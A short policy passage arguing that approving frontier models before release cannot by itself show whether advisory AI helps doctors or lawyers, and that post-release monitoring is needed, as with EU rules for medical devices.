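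Approving frontier models before release could keep a dangerous model away from the public, but evidence about whether a tool helps a doctor or a lawyer has to come from studying the product and the setting where people use it. Some of that evidence will arrive only after release, which is why European law requires medical device manufacturers to keep looking for problems. For advisory AI, it would therefore be a mistake to put all the effort into model approval.
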